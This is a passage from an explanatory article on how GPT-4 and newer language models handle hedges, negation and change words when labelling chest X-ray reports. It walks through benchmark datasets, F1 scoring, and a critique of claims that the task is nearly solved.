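# How language models misread hedges, negation and change words in chest X-ray reports

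## How chest X-ray reports word their findings, and how programs are tested on reading them

In a chest X-ray report, a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in medical images) describes what the X-ray shows and the likely cause. Researchers have long written programs that turn these reports into lists of findings (things that are or are not visible on the image), each with a status such as present, absent or uncertain. General-purpose language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 now do most of this work correctly from written instructions alone. Their mistakes tend to involve small words like "no", "may", "cleared" or "unchanged", which determine whether a finding is present, gone, uncertain, better or worse. Researchers disagree about the cause of these mistakes. Some think the models now make few real errors, and that most of the remaining ones come from mistakes in the tests' answer keys. Others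 think the models don't reliably apply radiologists' own usage, or that the wording is loose enough for two careful readers to defend different answers.

### The parts of a report and its readers

Most reports follow the same order. The indication gives the reason for the examination, usually a symptom and a question. *Exploring the Boundaries of GPT-4 in Radiology* (Liu, Hyland and colleagues, 2023) includes a sample whose indication is "Chest pain and bradycardia. Evaluate for pneumonia." The comparison line lists the earlier images the radiologist had available. The findings section covers the lungs, heart and bones in turn, and the impression condenses the findings into a conclusion of a line or two. The sections can vary even within a single hospital. According to *RTEX*, a paper on captioning X-ray exams automatically, some reports in the largest public collections have extra sections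 for history, examination or technique. A report may also open with a trainee's preliminary reading, followed by the final text that a senior radiologist approved, and the two do not always agree.

The main reader is the doctor who ordered the X-ray, who may go straight to the impression and often wants to know whether the patient is better than yesterday. Wu, Agu and colleagues (2021), in *Chest ImaGenome Dataset for Clinical Reasoning*, note that clinicians routinely use a series of X-rays to follow patients through treatment. They also found short reports that describe findings only by comparison, with phrases like "no change from previous". A reader can't tell from such a phrase what is on the image without the earlier report.

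Researchers need labelled images to train image classifiers, but paying radiologists to label hundreds of thousands is too expensive. Instead, a program extracts the status of each finding from the existing reports, and that status becomes the image's label. *Can Rule-Based Insights Enhance LLMs for Radiology Report Classification?* (2024) calls this distant supervision. If the program misses the word "cleared", it will label a healthy lung as diseased, and the classifier will be trained on that error.

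### Six terms

An opacity is any area that looks whiter than it should, whatever the cause. Consolidation means that fluid, pus, blood or cells have filled the lung's air spaces, most often because of pneumonia. Atelectasis is the partial collapse of a piece of lung. Oedema (American datasets write "edema") is excess fluid in the lung tissue, often caused by heart failure. A pleural effusion is fluid between the lung and the chest wall, and a pneumothorax is air in that same space.

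Several of these can look much alike on a single image, so radiologists have good reason to hedge. A white patch at the bottom of a lung might be atelectasis, consolidation or both. Pneumonia is even harder to identify because it is a diagnosis, not an appearance. Wu and colleagues put it in a separate category of diseases for this reason, noting that such descriptions often depend on information about the patient from outside the image.

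### One finding, four statuses

Here is an invented report that names consolidation in the same way throughout its findings section.

> INDICATION: Fever and cough. Evaluate for pneumonia.
> COMPARISON: Chest radiograph from two days earlier.
> FINDINGS: Consolidation in the left lower lobe has increased. Consolidation in the right upper lobe has cleared. There is no consolidation in the left upper lobe. A hazy opacity at the right base may represent consolidation. No pleural effusion or pneumothorax.
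> IMPRESSION: Worsening left lower lobe consolidation, concerning for pneumonia. Possible consolidation at the right base.

| Place | Deciding words | Kind | Status today | Change since last image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left lower lobe | "has increased" | change word | present | worsening |
| Right upper lobe | "has cleared" | change word | absent | improving |
| Left upper lobe | "no" | negation | absent | none given |
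| Right base | "may represent" | hedge | uncertain | none given |

"Cleared" is a change word, which compares the image with an earlier one, but it also means that the finding is no longer there. A program that looks only for "no" and "without" will therefore count the right upper lobe as diseased. The other difficulty is scope, the part of the sentence to which a negation, hedge or change word applies. In "no pleural effusion or pneumothorax", the negation applies to both findings. In "no new consolidation", it applies only to "new", so an old consolidation may well remain. In the impression, "concerning for" makes the pneumonia uncertain but not the consolidation.

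The best place to count how often radiologists write this way is MIMIC-CXR, the public collection behind most of the tests in this field. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes 227,835 imaging studies of 65,379 patients who came to the emergency department of one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The 377,110 images date from 2011 to 2016, according to *Enhancing diagnostic deep learning via self-supervised pretraining on large-scale, unlabeled non-medical images*.

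In *UR2-MLLM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) searched the collection for 35 hedges and found 155,542 uses in 276,778 reports, or 0.56 per report and 1.17% of all words. The words "likely" (33,645 uses), "may" (23,009) and "appears" (19,243) account for 48.8% of the uses. The phrases "consistent with", "concerning for", "compatible with" and "suggestive of" account for another 22.3%.

These figures are rough. The number of reports is larger than the 227,835 studies that Johnson and colleagues count in the whole collection. If the smaller number is the right divisor, the average rises to 0.68 hedges per report, which makes little difference. The more serious limitation is that the search matched words, not meaning, so "The heart appears normal" counts as a hedge even though the radiologist may have no real doubt.

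Change words are at least as common. *Learning to Exploit Temporal Structure for Biomedical Vision-Language Processing* (Bannur, Hyland and colleagues, 2023) found that about 40% of MIMIC-CXR reports explicitly describe a change in some finding, and that 67% of the patients have at least two studies to compare. It also lists 44 change words, which a radiologist reviewed. Most of them clearly indicate change ("worsened", "smaller", "resolved"), but the list includes "enlarged" and "elevated", and a radiologist who writes that the heart is enlarged is usually describing its current size, not a change since an earlier X-ray.

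### Three generations of labellers

A labeller is a program that turns a free-text report into a list of findings and their status. Early labellers used rules. Abdullah and Kim (2025), in *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies*, trace their development from NegEx, which used simple text patterns to spot negation, through NegBio, which added sentence grammar and a category for uncertainty, to the CheXpert labeller, which refined the rules for both negation and uncertainty. CheXpert marks each of 14 observations as positive, negative, uncertain or blank, where blank means that the report does not mention it. The spreadsheets that accompany MIMIC-CXR code these as 1, 0, −1 and an empty cell, according to *Designing a computer-assisted diagnosis system for cardiomegaly detection and radiology report generation*. Such rules work poorly on sentence structures that their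 programmers did not foresee.

CheXbert uses a trained model instead of rules. The model is BERT, an earlier type of language model that classifies text but does not write it, trained on the output of an existing labeller and on radiologists' annotations. It can take in only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, which limits its use on long reports.

The newest labellers are general-purpose language models. A researcher gives the model an instruction and the report, and the model returns an answer. This is called zero-shot prompting if the prompt contains no worked examples, and few-shot prompting if it contains a few. Researchers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the task.

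A newer type of program does not always label reports better. Abdullah and Kim fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen1.5-0.5B, and compared it with two older labellers, CheXbert and CheXpert, on 687 MIMIC-CXR reports that two radiologists had labelled. Their model's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses, was 0.901, compared with 0.905 for CheXbert and 0.886 for CheXpert. The gap between their model and CheXbert was not statistically significant. Their model has 464 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, so the result doesn't show what the largest models can do, but it does show how well CheXpert's hand-written rules already worked. Rules and models also combine well. In *Can Rule-Based Insights Enhance LLMs for Radiology Report Classification?*, a system that gave GPT-4 Turbo the output of a rule-based labeller did better than either alone.

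### The tests, and who wrote the answers

Researchers test these programs mainly on four tasks. Most of the questions come from three datasets, Chest ImaGenome, MS-CXR-T and RadNLI. All three draw on MIMIC-CXR, so almost everything below reflects how radiologists at one hospital write. Access to the data is restricted. PhysioNet's *MS-CXR-T* (2023), for example, is open only to users with credentials, so its test items are less likely to be in a language model's training data, though they could be.

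In status labelling, the program receives a sentence or a report and gives the status of each finding. For "There is no consolidation in the left upper lobe", the right answer is absent. Chest ImaGenome is a large source of such questions. Wu and colleagues ran a rule-based program over 217,013 reports and recorded which findings the radiologist had affirmed or denied for each part of the chest. Labels produced automatically like this are called silver labels, and those that people have checked are called gold labels. The team drew 500 patients at random for the gold labels. A radiologist and another doctor corrected the program's output sentence by sentence and settled their disagreements by consensus, although one person alone did the final steps. Agreement was high (0.984) on a sample that two people labelled independently. However, the checkers saw the program's answer before giving their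 own, and people who work that way tend to let borderline answers stand.

For this dataset, Wu and colleagues told their annotators to count a probable finding as true, because uncertain cases were beyond the scope of the project. Liu and colleagues followed the same rule when they built a status test from the gold sentences, with 1,955 items on four findings. They merged CheXbert's "uncertain" answers into "present" so that its scores would be comparable. *RTEX* also treats uncertain labels as positive. On a test of this design, the opacity at the right base, which "may represent consolidation", has the same correct answer as a consolidation that the radiologist is sure of, so a program could ignore every such hedge without lowering its score.

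Progression labelling classifies a finding as improving, stable or worsening. "Consolidation in the left lower lobe has increased" should be labelled worsening. Chest ImaGenome also contains 678,543 silver labels for progression, each tied to a part of the chest. They are less accurate than the status labels. When Wu and colleagues scored whole reports against the gold set, the rule-based program had an F1 of 0.94 for status and 0.80 for change, and it missed about a quarter of the changes. They attribute this to the program working through one sentence at a time, when a comparison often runs across several sentences or refers back to the previous report.

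Bannur and colleagues built MS-CXR-T to get cleaner labels. A board-certified radiologist checked silver labels from Chest ImaGenome against the reports and accepted or rejected each one. The accepted labels and those from the existing gold set gave 1,326 progression labels for five findings: consolidation, oedema, pleural effusion, pneumonia and pneumothorax. The team excluded every study in which one finding had more than one progression label, such as a left effusion that grew while the right one stayed the same. The invented report above would be excluded because its consolidation worsens on the left and clears on the right.

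In the newer dataset *CheXTemporal* (2026), radiologists compared pairs of images without seeing the reports. Each of its 1,497 examples covers one finding on one pair of images, and in 251 of them, about one in six, the finding changed differently in different regions. *CheXTemporal* has five labels for change instead of the three in MS-CXR-T, because it treats "new" and "resolved" as separate categories. Only MS-CXR-T directly tests how well a model reads reports, because its labels describe what a radiologist wrote, while those of *CheXTemporal* describe the images.

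How researchers ask the question matters too. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a whole report and the name of one finding, and allowed three answers: improving, stable or worsened. They offered no "not mentioned" option, so a model that missed the finding still had to choose one of the three.

Sentence similarity is a simpler test, in which the program decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. MS-CXR-T has 361 such pairs, all about change, of which 141 have the same meaning and 220 contradict each other. For example, "unchanged small-to-moderate right pleural effusion" means the same as "stable small-to-moderate right pleural effusion". "Interval worsening of the right-sided pneumothorax" contradicts "interval resolution of the right-sided pneumothorax", where "interval" means since the last image. The team made 244 of the pairs by swapping one change word for another and found the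 other 117 by matching real sentences about the same finding. They then removed pairs whose difference was ambiguous, and the radiologist who labelled the rest removed any that were not clear paraphrases or clear contradictions. This filtering makes the answers reliable, but it also makes the test easier than the original reports.

Natural language inference is stricter. The program reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides how they relate:

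- Entailment means that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. "No pleural effusion or pneumothorax" entails "No pneumothorax". The reverse does not hold, so the order of the sentences matters.
- Contradiction means that both cannot be true, as with "There are also small bilateral pleural effusions" and "No pleural effusions".
- Neutral covers everything else. "Normal cardiomediastinal silhouette" (the outline of the heart and the centre of the chest) is neutral towards "Cardiomediastinal silhouette is unchanged", because an abnormal outline can also stay the same from one day to the next.

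The last two pairs come from RadNLI, a dataset that Miura, Zhang and colleagues presented in *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation* (2020). They sampled 480 pairs of similar sentences from MIMIC-CXR, and a medical expert and a language-processing expert labelled each pair in both directions. The two settled disagreements in discussion with another language-processing expert. The resulting 960 items are split evenly into a validation set, for tuning a program, and a test set. Liu and colleagues also made a similarity test of 145 pairs from RadNLI by dropping the neutral ones.

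The prompt for the full inference test defines contradiction as a case in which the hypothesis "can NOT be inferred from the premise". Taken literally, this also covers neutral pairs, since a reader can't infer that an outline is unchanged from a statement that it is normal. Some of the errors on this test may therefore be partly due to the instructions.

### F1 and macro averaging

Two quantities lie behind F1. Precision is the share of a program's answers of a given kind that are right. Recall is the share of the true cases that it finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

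F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low. If ten reports describe an improving finding and a program labels four of them as improving, with no false alarms, its precision is 1.0 and its recall is 0.4. The ordinary average of the two is 0.70, but F1 is 0.57.

Now put those ten reports among ninety others in an invented progression test:

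| Correct label | Reports | Program: stable | Program: worsening | Program: improving | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 70 | 68 | 2 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Worsening | 20 | 3 | 17 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Improving | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.57 |

The program is right on 89 of 100 reports even though it misses most of the improvements. Macro averaging makes such misses count for more by computing the score for each category separately and taking the plain mean, so that ten improving reports weigh as much as seventy stable ones. Here macro F1 is (0.93 + 0.85 + 0.57) / 3 = 0.78, and macro accuracy, the mean of the three recalls, is 0.74. Micro F1 pools all the answers before computing the score. When each report has exactly one label, it equals plain accuracy, which here is 0.89.

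The choice between accuracy and macro accuracy matters on MS-CXR-T, where 67% of the pneumonia labels are "worsening". A program that always answered "worsening" would have an accuracy of 67% but a macro accuracy of 33%, so Liu and colleagues report macro accuracy on this task. However, macro accuracy is noisy when a category is small. Only 8% of the 237 pneumonia labels, about 19 reports, are "improving", and one error among them lowers the macro accuracy for pneumonia by almost two percentage points.

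## The view that the problem is nearly solved

In 2023 Liu and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Health Futures, tested GPT-4 on seven kinds of task with radiology text. They concluded that it was near the performance ceiling on several of them, and they called progression labelling "nearly solved". GPT-4 is now several generations old and its scores are out of date, but the study is still the fullest case for this view, because the team checked each of the model's errors to see whether the model or the answer key was wrong.

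The set-up was simple, which is part of the argument. The team compared the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and two older OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, with the best specialised program for each task. They did not tune the wording of their prompts. In a typical prompt, they told the model that it was a radiologist, described the task, specified the answer format and asked for a short explanation after the answer. Where instructions alone fell short, they added worked examples, either a fixed random set or the ones most similar to the item being tested. For natural language inference, they also had the model write out its reasoning before answering (chain of thought). The evaluation cost about 5,000 dollars.

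Five of the seven tasks depend on hedges, negation or change words. The last column gives the share of all test items that the team judged GPT-4 to have actually got wrong.

| Task | Items | GPT-4 | Specialised program | Genuine mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity, change words (MS-CXR-T) | 361 | 97.3% accuracy | 87.8% | 0.0% |
| Sentence similarity (RadNLI) | 145 | 94.1% accuracy | 90.5% | 0.7% |
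| Natural language inference (RadNLI) | 480 | 89.3 macro F1 | 79.8 | 5.8% |
| Status of four findings (Chest ImaGenome) | 1,955 | 97.9 micro F1, with ten similar examples | 73.6 | 0.3% |
| Progression (MS-CXR-T) | 1,326 | 95.7% to 99.4% macro accuracy | 91.8% to 100% | 0.4% |

The gap of almost ten points in the first row slightly overstates GPT-4's advantage over the specialised model, BioViL-T, which was never given the question. *Learning to Exploit Temporal Structure for Biomedical Vision-Language Processing* tested BioViL-T by turning each sentence into a vector and calling a pair paraphrases if the directions of their vectors were similar enough to pass a cut-off. ChatGPT was given the question and scored 92.0%, so a good part of the gap came from being able to put the question to the model.

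On progression, GPT-4 scored above 95% for all five findings:

| Macro accuracy (%) | Pleural effusion | Consolidation | Pneumonia | Pneumothorax | Oedema |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 91.0 | 84.8 | 84.5 | 93.0 | 89.8 |
| GPT-4 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 96.4 | 99.4 | 96.8 |
| Silver labels | 98.1 | 91.8 | 96.6 | 100.0 | 97.6 |

The improvement over ChatGPT is the best reason here for optimism. Scores for consolidation and pneumonia, the two findings that ChatGPT handled worst, each rose by more than ten points with a better model and no extra training on radiology.

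The silver labels outperform GPT-4 on three findings, but the comparison favors them because many of the test's labels began as silver labels. The test excludes the ones that the radiologist rejected, and so probably excludes some of the harder sentences. Smaller programs also do well on it. *Longitudinal Report Generation for Multimodal Brain MRI* (2026) describes a small trained tagger built for brain scans. Its labels agree with those of MS-CXR-T at a kappa of 0.89 (kappa is agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1), excluding cases where the tagger did not detect the finding. A high score on this test is therefore weaker evidence of careful reading than it looks.

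### How the team sorted the errors

A raw score counts every disagreement with the answer key as an error. Liu and colleagues split these disagreements into label noise, where the key is wrong and the model is right; ambiguous cases, where a careful reader could defend either answer; and genuine mistakes, which are all the rest. Their mistake rate is the number of genuine mistakes divided by the number of test items. Members of the team sorted the cases that needed only ordinary English and passed those that needed medical knowledge to one board-certified radiologist.

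On progression, GPT-4 disagreed with the key 34 times. The team attributed 21 of these disagreements to ambiguity and 7 to label noise, which leaves 6 genuine mistakes. An appendix table gives the rate of genuine mistakes as "13 / 1326 (0.4%)", but 13 in 1,326 is 1.0%. The right count must be 6, because the same table puts genuine mistakes at 18% of the 34 errors, and 6 in 1,326 is 0.45%, which the table gives as 0.4%. On the status test, 20 of the 30 errors were ambiguous, 5 were label noise and 5 were genuine.

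The team illustrates its ambiguous category with a hedge, a finding that the report leaves uncertain and that an annotator could mark as present or absent. In the 20 ambiguous errors on the status test, the report presents the disease as a possibility. One sentence rules out large effusions but adds that "trace effusions will be difficult to exclude"; the key marks effusion as absent, and GPT-4 answered present. Many of the 21 ambiguous progression errors also involve findings that were uncertain to begin with. The error rates of under 1% therefore largely describe how GPT-4 reads reports once most of the hedges it was marked wrong on are excluded, which leaves much of the question of whether models can handle hedges unanswered.

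Most of GPT-4's errors on the MS-CXR-T sentence pairs, which test change words, came from pairs like "interval improvement in mild pulmonary edema" and "interval decrease in mild pulmonary edema". The answer key labels these as paraphrases. GPT-4 answered that they differ because one describes the patient's condition and the other the amount of fluid. The radiologist found this pedantic but understandable, and, similarly, the team classed such errors as ambiguous. Yet several of the same researchers had built the dataset and had already filtered out its ambiguous pairs. The team had also asked GPT-4 only whether the two sentences agree "regarding the change information". Less oedema is an improvement by that standard, so GPT-4's answers look like plain errors.

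If every ambiguous case counts against GPT-4 and only label noise is excused, its error rate rises from 0.45% to 2.0% on progression and from 0.3% to 1.3% on status. On the MS-CXR-T pairs, it rises from zero to at most 2.8%. These rates are still low, and a supporter of the view can fairly say that GPT-4 read about 98% of the items correctly even under this strictest count.

But the denominators include many easy items. The sample sentence in the status prompt describes the outline of the heart and mentions none of the four findings, so the right answer for all four is "not mentioned". Only the hedged sentences test how well a model reads hedges, and the paper gives no separate error rate for them.

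The sorting also has weaknesses. The reviewers looked only at answers that disagreed with the key, so they removed ambiguous sentences from the mistakes but left them among the right answers when GPT-4 matched the key. They also did not notice when GPT-4 matched a wrong label. They saw GPT-4's explanations as they sorted, and a fluent explanation makes an answer easier to defend. The paper gives no figure for how often two people sorting independently would have agreed, and the people who did the first pass had also run the experiment.

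### Letting the model answer "uncertain"

On the status test, zero-shot GPT-4 did poorly on pneumonia, with an F1 of 75.7. One of two remedies that worked was to put ten examples in the prompt, which raised the macro F1 over the four findings from 91.5 to 96.6, or to 97.5 when the examples were similar to the test item. Liu and colleagues think the examples were necessary because the instructions did not make clear how to label uncertain cases. If so, GPT-4 picked up the dataset's convention for hedged findings from the examples, which helped it match the answer key but is little evidence of whether it had recognised the hedges before.

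The team's other remedy, deferral, was to let GPT-4 answer "uncertain" as well as present or absent, and to leave the uncertain answers out of the scoring. Scores improved for every finding, and macro F1 rose from 91.5 to 97.4.

| Finding | F1, no deferral | Positive cases scored | F1, with deferral | Positive cases scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 95.3 | 176 | 98.5 | 103 |
| Atelectasis | 97.8 | 233 | 99.0 | 154 |
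| Pneumonia | 75.7 | 111 | 92.3 | 16 |
| Pneumothorax | 97.3 | 18 | 100.0 | 17 |

The pneumonia score rose by almost 17 points to 92.3, but it covers only the easier reports that remained after 95 of the 111 positive cases were deferred. With only 16 positives left, one more miss would lower the score by about three points. Over all four findings, the positive cases fell from 538 to 290. Unless a person reads the deferred reports, a hospital that wants a list of patients with possible pneumonia would get an accurate list that leaves out most of them, and a researcher labelling X-rays to train a classifier would have 16 positive examples instead of 111.

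GPT-4 was often right to defer. Radiologists tend to report pneumonia as a possibility, so "uncertain" is a faithful reading of many of these sentences. But the answer key has no "uncertain" label, so the experiment cannot distinguish hedges that GPT-4 recognised from plain sentences that it did not understand. The deferrals included both. When GPT-4 could not defer, it failed to connect "linear opacities" with atelectasis. When it could, it answered "uncertain", and the score no longer reflected this gap in its knowledge.

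The eight errors that remained after deferral are harder to reconcile with this view. Two were label noise and two were genuine mistakes. The others were mostly sentences where, according to the team, GPT-4 should have answered "uncertain" but answered "absent". One says that the appearance "could be due to infection", and GPT-4 marked pneumonia as absent. A reader could call that case ambiguous if "uncertain" were not an option, but it was, and GPT-4 missed the hedge. The team still did not count these errors as genuine mistakes.

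Newer models show a similar trade-off on a different test. Sinha and McDonald (2026), in *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, ran 13 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on RadQA, a set of questions that physicians wrote about reports they had not seen. The model has to quote the answer from the report or decline, and a quarter of the questions have no answer in the report. Adding one example of an unanswerable question to a prompt that already had two answerable ones made 12 of the 13 models decline more often. They withdrew 272 answers to questions that the report does answer, and three-quarters of those answers had been good (an F1 of at least 0.5 against the correct passage). False answers fell by a net 55, and most of that drop came from one model.

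RadQA does not test hedges, so its results only show how models behave when they may decline to answer. Eleven of the 13 models had zero-shot F1 scores within 0.07 of each other, but some answered unanswerable questions more than twice as often as others.

### Asking the same question five times

GPT-4 can give different answers to the same prompt, even with its randomness setting at zero. Liu and colleagues therefore ran the model five times on four of the tests and took the majority answer, a method called self-consistency. This barely changed the scores. Accuracy on the MS-CXR-T pairs went from an average of 97.3% to 97.2%, and macro F1 on natural language inference went from 89.3 to 89.2.

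The team attributes this to noise from the ambiguous cases and stresses that voting corrected most of the mistakes that GPT-4 made in only a minority of runs. That is true, but there were few such mistakes. The paper's percentages imply that GPT-4 made about 36 genuine mistakes across the four tests. It made 30 of them in all five runs, and voting corrected 5. Repeating the question will not expose a misreading that occurs every time.

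About 31 of the 36 come from natural language inference, the task on which the "nearly solved" claim is weakest. More than half of GPT-4's errors there were genuine, many of them because it did not know some point of radiology usage, and the team do not include inference among the tasks near the ceiling. Inference is also the strictest test of negation and change words in the set.

Liu and colleagues accept that mistakes "cannot be fully ruled out" and conclude that "a human in the loop is still required for safety-critical applications". They also want better quality control in the tests. The advice is sensible, but the reviewer still has to find the mistakes. Deferral flags sentences where GPT-4's answer is uncertain, and voting flags those where its answers vary. Neither would flag the 30 stable mistakes, where GPT-4 gave the same answer with a confident explanation each time, so a reviewer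 would have to read everything to find them.

### Scores for newer models

Someone who holds this view today would say that newer models have solved the problem. That may be true, but there is little published evidence from the same tests. General-purpose models from 2025 and 2026 appear to have no published scores on the MS-CXR-T sentence pairs, on progression labels read from MS-CXR-T reports, or on the status test with four findings.

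Researchers have since used the data in other ways. *From Compound Figures to Medical Multi-image Reasoning* (2025) uses the 1,326 progression labels but gives the models the X-rays instead of the reports, so its scores measure how well they interpret images. In *RadPhi-3* (2024), Ranjit, Srivastav and Ganu tried their small radiology model on the sentence pairs and printed sample answers without a score. The closest study to a repeat is *Standardizing Longitudinal Chest X-ray Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (2026), in which Wang, Figueredo and colleagues tested newer open models on single sentences from Chest ImaGenome and found them weakest on "worsened".

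RadNLI is the exception, and the newer model scored lower on it. In *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports*, Thomas, Varma and colleagues (2025) scored GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 successor to GPT-4, at 77.5% accuracy and a macro F1 of 78.0, compared with the 87.8 GPT-4 had reached in 2023 without chain of thought. They ran the test as a side check, because they needed an automatic way to label sentences and wanted to know whether GPT-4o would do it better than a small specialised model, which got 80.0% accuracy. Their prompt asked only for the label.

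It would be surprising if GPT-4o read reports worse than its predecessor, so the prompt probably explains at least some of the gap. But a hospital will write its own prompt, and it has no reason to expect that prompt to work as well as the best one in a paper.

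## The view that models do not reliably apply radiology's own usage

Radiologists use some ordinary words in their own way and leave out steps that a colleague fills in automatically. On this view, knowing general English is not enough to understand their reports. A model may also know what a word means to a radiologist and still not apply that meaning when reading a report.

The best evidence for this view comes from Liu and colleagues, in the same study where they called progression labelling "nearly solved". After setting aside label noise and ambiguous cases, they found that most of GPT-4's remaining mistakes involved "nuanced domain knowledge". Radiology wording also differs from other medical writing. Miura and colleagues found that a model they trained on MedNLI, a set of inference questions from general hospital notes, did not work well on radiology reports. Their model was far weaker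 than GPT-4, so the result is better evidence about radiology wording than about how current models perform.

### Two misread changes

Liu and colleagues print two of GPT-4's six genuine mistakes on progression. In one report, a "small focus of hemorrhage or atelectasis" at the base of the right lung, left over from an operation, "has cleared". The answer key lists consolidation as improving, but GPT-4 classified it as stable, with the explanation that the report did not mention it.

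In the other example, the radiologist describes "increased interstitial opacity" (whiteness in the tissue between the air spaces), full-looking blood vessels, and Kerley B lines, which are short lines that appear when fluid thickens the partitions in the lung. The radiologist adds that this "is consistent with mild to moderate pulmonary edema". The answer key labels the oedema as worsening, but GPT-4 again answered "stable".

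A reader needs four inferences to get from each sentence to its label:

| Inference | Haemorrhage sentence | Oedema sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the finding | The word "consolidation" is absent, so the reader has to find it in "hemorrhage" | "Pulmonary edema" appears by name |
| Link sign and diagnosis | Blood in the air spaces can look like consolidation | Opacity, full vessels and Kerley B lines are signs of oedema |
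| Find the scope of the change word | "Has cleared" applies to the whole phrase "hemorrhage or atelectasis" | "Increased" describes the opacity, and carries over to the oedema that explains it |
| Choose the label | The patch has gone, and "improving" is the nearest option | There is more fluid, so "worsening" |

GPT-4's explanations suggest that it failed at a different step in each case. It listed the "small focus of hemorrhage or atelectasis" among the report's findings but did not connect the phrase with consolidation. In the oedema sentence, it identified the oedema but wrote that the text gave no information about a change in it. This means that it took "increased" to describe only the opacity, which is the word it modifies grammatically.

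These explanations are only weak evidence of how GPT-4 went wrong, because it wrote them after its answers and they may just be plausible justifications.

A model may also not need to make these inferences when it has the full report. The sample report in the progression prompt describes "new interstitial opacities" that are "most consistent with moderate pulmonary edema", which is close to the wording that GPT-4 misread. But the report's impression reads "New moderate pulmonary edema", so a model can take the answer from there. Repetition like this probably explains part of GPT-4's high score on the task.

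### Is haemorrhage a kind of consolidation?

Liu and colleagues write that GPT-4 failed to see "that hemorrhage is a type of consolidation", but haemorrhage is more precisely a cause of consolidation, as pneumonia is, because blood can fill the air spaces. The *Fleischner Society Glossary of Terms for Thoracic Imaging* (Bankier, MacMahon and colleagues, 2024), written by an international group of chest specialists, defines consolidation by its appearance and mechanism. It adds that the term "does not indicate the pathologic nature of the condition" behind it.

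Bleeding also does not always produce consolidation. According to Bankier and colleagues, a faint rim around a nodule on a CT scan often reflects local bleeding, and they class that rim as ground-glass opacity, a haze too thin to hide the vessels behind it. It is reasonable to infer consolidation from haemorrhage on a chest X-ray, but haemorrhage does not imply consolidation by definition.

The words "or atelectasis" cast more doubt on the answer key. Bankier and colleagues distinguish air that the body has absorbed, as when the lung collapses in atelectasis, from air that fluid or tumour has replaced. The radiologist did not know which of the two had caused the patch. If it was blood, a consolidation has probably cleared, but if it was collapse, there may never have been a consolidation, and GPT-4 was right that the report did not mention one.

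Other label schemes would not clearly support the answer key. In Chest ImaGenome, the source of these labels, Wu and colleagues list "alveolar hemorrhage" (bleeding into the air spaces) as a disease and "consolidation" as a separate anatomical finding. They also say that grouping phrases into anatomical findings is somewhat subjective. *Enhancing chest X-ray datasets with privacy-preserving large language models and multi-type annotations* (2024) counts pneumonia as consolidation but puts atelectasis only under the broader heading of lung opacity. Haemorrhage appears under neither.

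The review process could not easily have corrected a doubtful label, because the radiologist who checked the MS-CXR-T labels could only accept or reject them. The radiologist had no way to record that a finding was improving but might not have been consolidation. According to PhysioNet, a second radiologist annotated only a subset, without seeing the labels.

The sentence clearly supports the label of an improved lung opacity, whether the patch was blood or collapse, but MS-CXR-T has no category for opacity. The case seems ambiguous by the team's own definition, and counting it that way would cut the genuine progression mistakes from six to five. GPT-4 still gave a poor answer, because the sentence describes nothing as stable. But the example supports this view less strongly than its place in the paper suggests.

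### Increased compared with what?

The oedema example is stronger because other researchers also treat worsening signs of oedema as worsening oedema. *Temporal Inversion for Learning Interval Change in Chest X-Rays* (2026) lists phrases for worsening oedema, including "Increasing perihilar opacities" (near the centre of the chest) and "Worsening interstitial markings", neither of which contains the word oedema.

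The answer key's label may also have a simpler explanation. Chest ImaGenome has a single category called "pulmonary edema/hazy opacity", which the MS-CXR-T team renamed "edema", according to PhysioNet. Under the original category, more haze counts as more oedema without any medical inference. The prompt gave GPT-4 only the word "Edema" and did not mention that the category had originally included hazy opacity.

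One real objection is that "increased" does not always compare an image with an earlier one. Bankier and colleagues define consolidation as "increased attenuation", meaning denser than normal lung, and one of the findings in Chest ImaGenome is "increased reticular markings", which a patient can have on a first X-ray. A radiologist who writes "increased interstitial opacity" could mean more opacity than normal, and GPT-4's remark that the text gives no information about a change would then be correct. The report's other sentences and its comparison line would normally show which meaning was intended. The reviewing team, who had a radiologist to consult, called the answer a genuine mistake, and it probably was.

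This mistake matters more than mislabelling a patch of old blood. Wu and colleagues note that managing a patient's fluids is one of the most routine reasons for ordering a chest X-ray, because the result helps a doctor decide whether to give more fluid or a drug that removes it. If a patient's lungs are filling up, a label of "stable" could lead to the wrong treatment.

### How the answer options turned a miss into "stable"

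Both mistakes ended in the same label, in large part because the prompt had no "not mentioned" option. For the oedema, GPT-4 wrote that since it could not tell how the condition had changed, "we assume it is stable".

The answer options hid the misreadings, though they did not cause them. In the status test, the same team let GPT-4 answer "not mentioned". If that option had been available here, the haemorrhage answer would probably have been "not mentioned", and a reviewer could have searched for such cases. When the answer is "stable", a reviewer cannot tell from it whether the model failed to understand the report or the report describes no change.

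A model that answers "stable" by default may also get credit it doesn't deserve. According to PhysioNet, 40% of the 1,326 items, or about 530, are labeled stable, and a model that overlooks the finding on one of these and defaults to "stable" still gets it right. The default produces errors only on the other 800 or so items, where something changed. Nobody has reported how often GPT-4 was right in this way, though its explanations on the correct items would give some idea.

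Adding more classes for change would not solve this. The Radiological Society of North America's *MIMIC-CXR anatomy-specific progression labels for chest radiographs* (2024) adds "new" to "improved", "unchanged" and "worsened", but none of these fits when a model finds nothing. People also blur the distinction between absent and unchanged findings. The phrase list in *Temporal Inversion for Learning Interval Change in Chest X-Rays* puts "No new signs of fluid overload" under stable oedema, although the phrase could also describe a patient who never had oedema.

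### Other words that GPT-4 misread

The remaining examples come from the sentence-similarity, inference and status tests.

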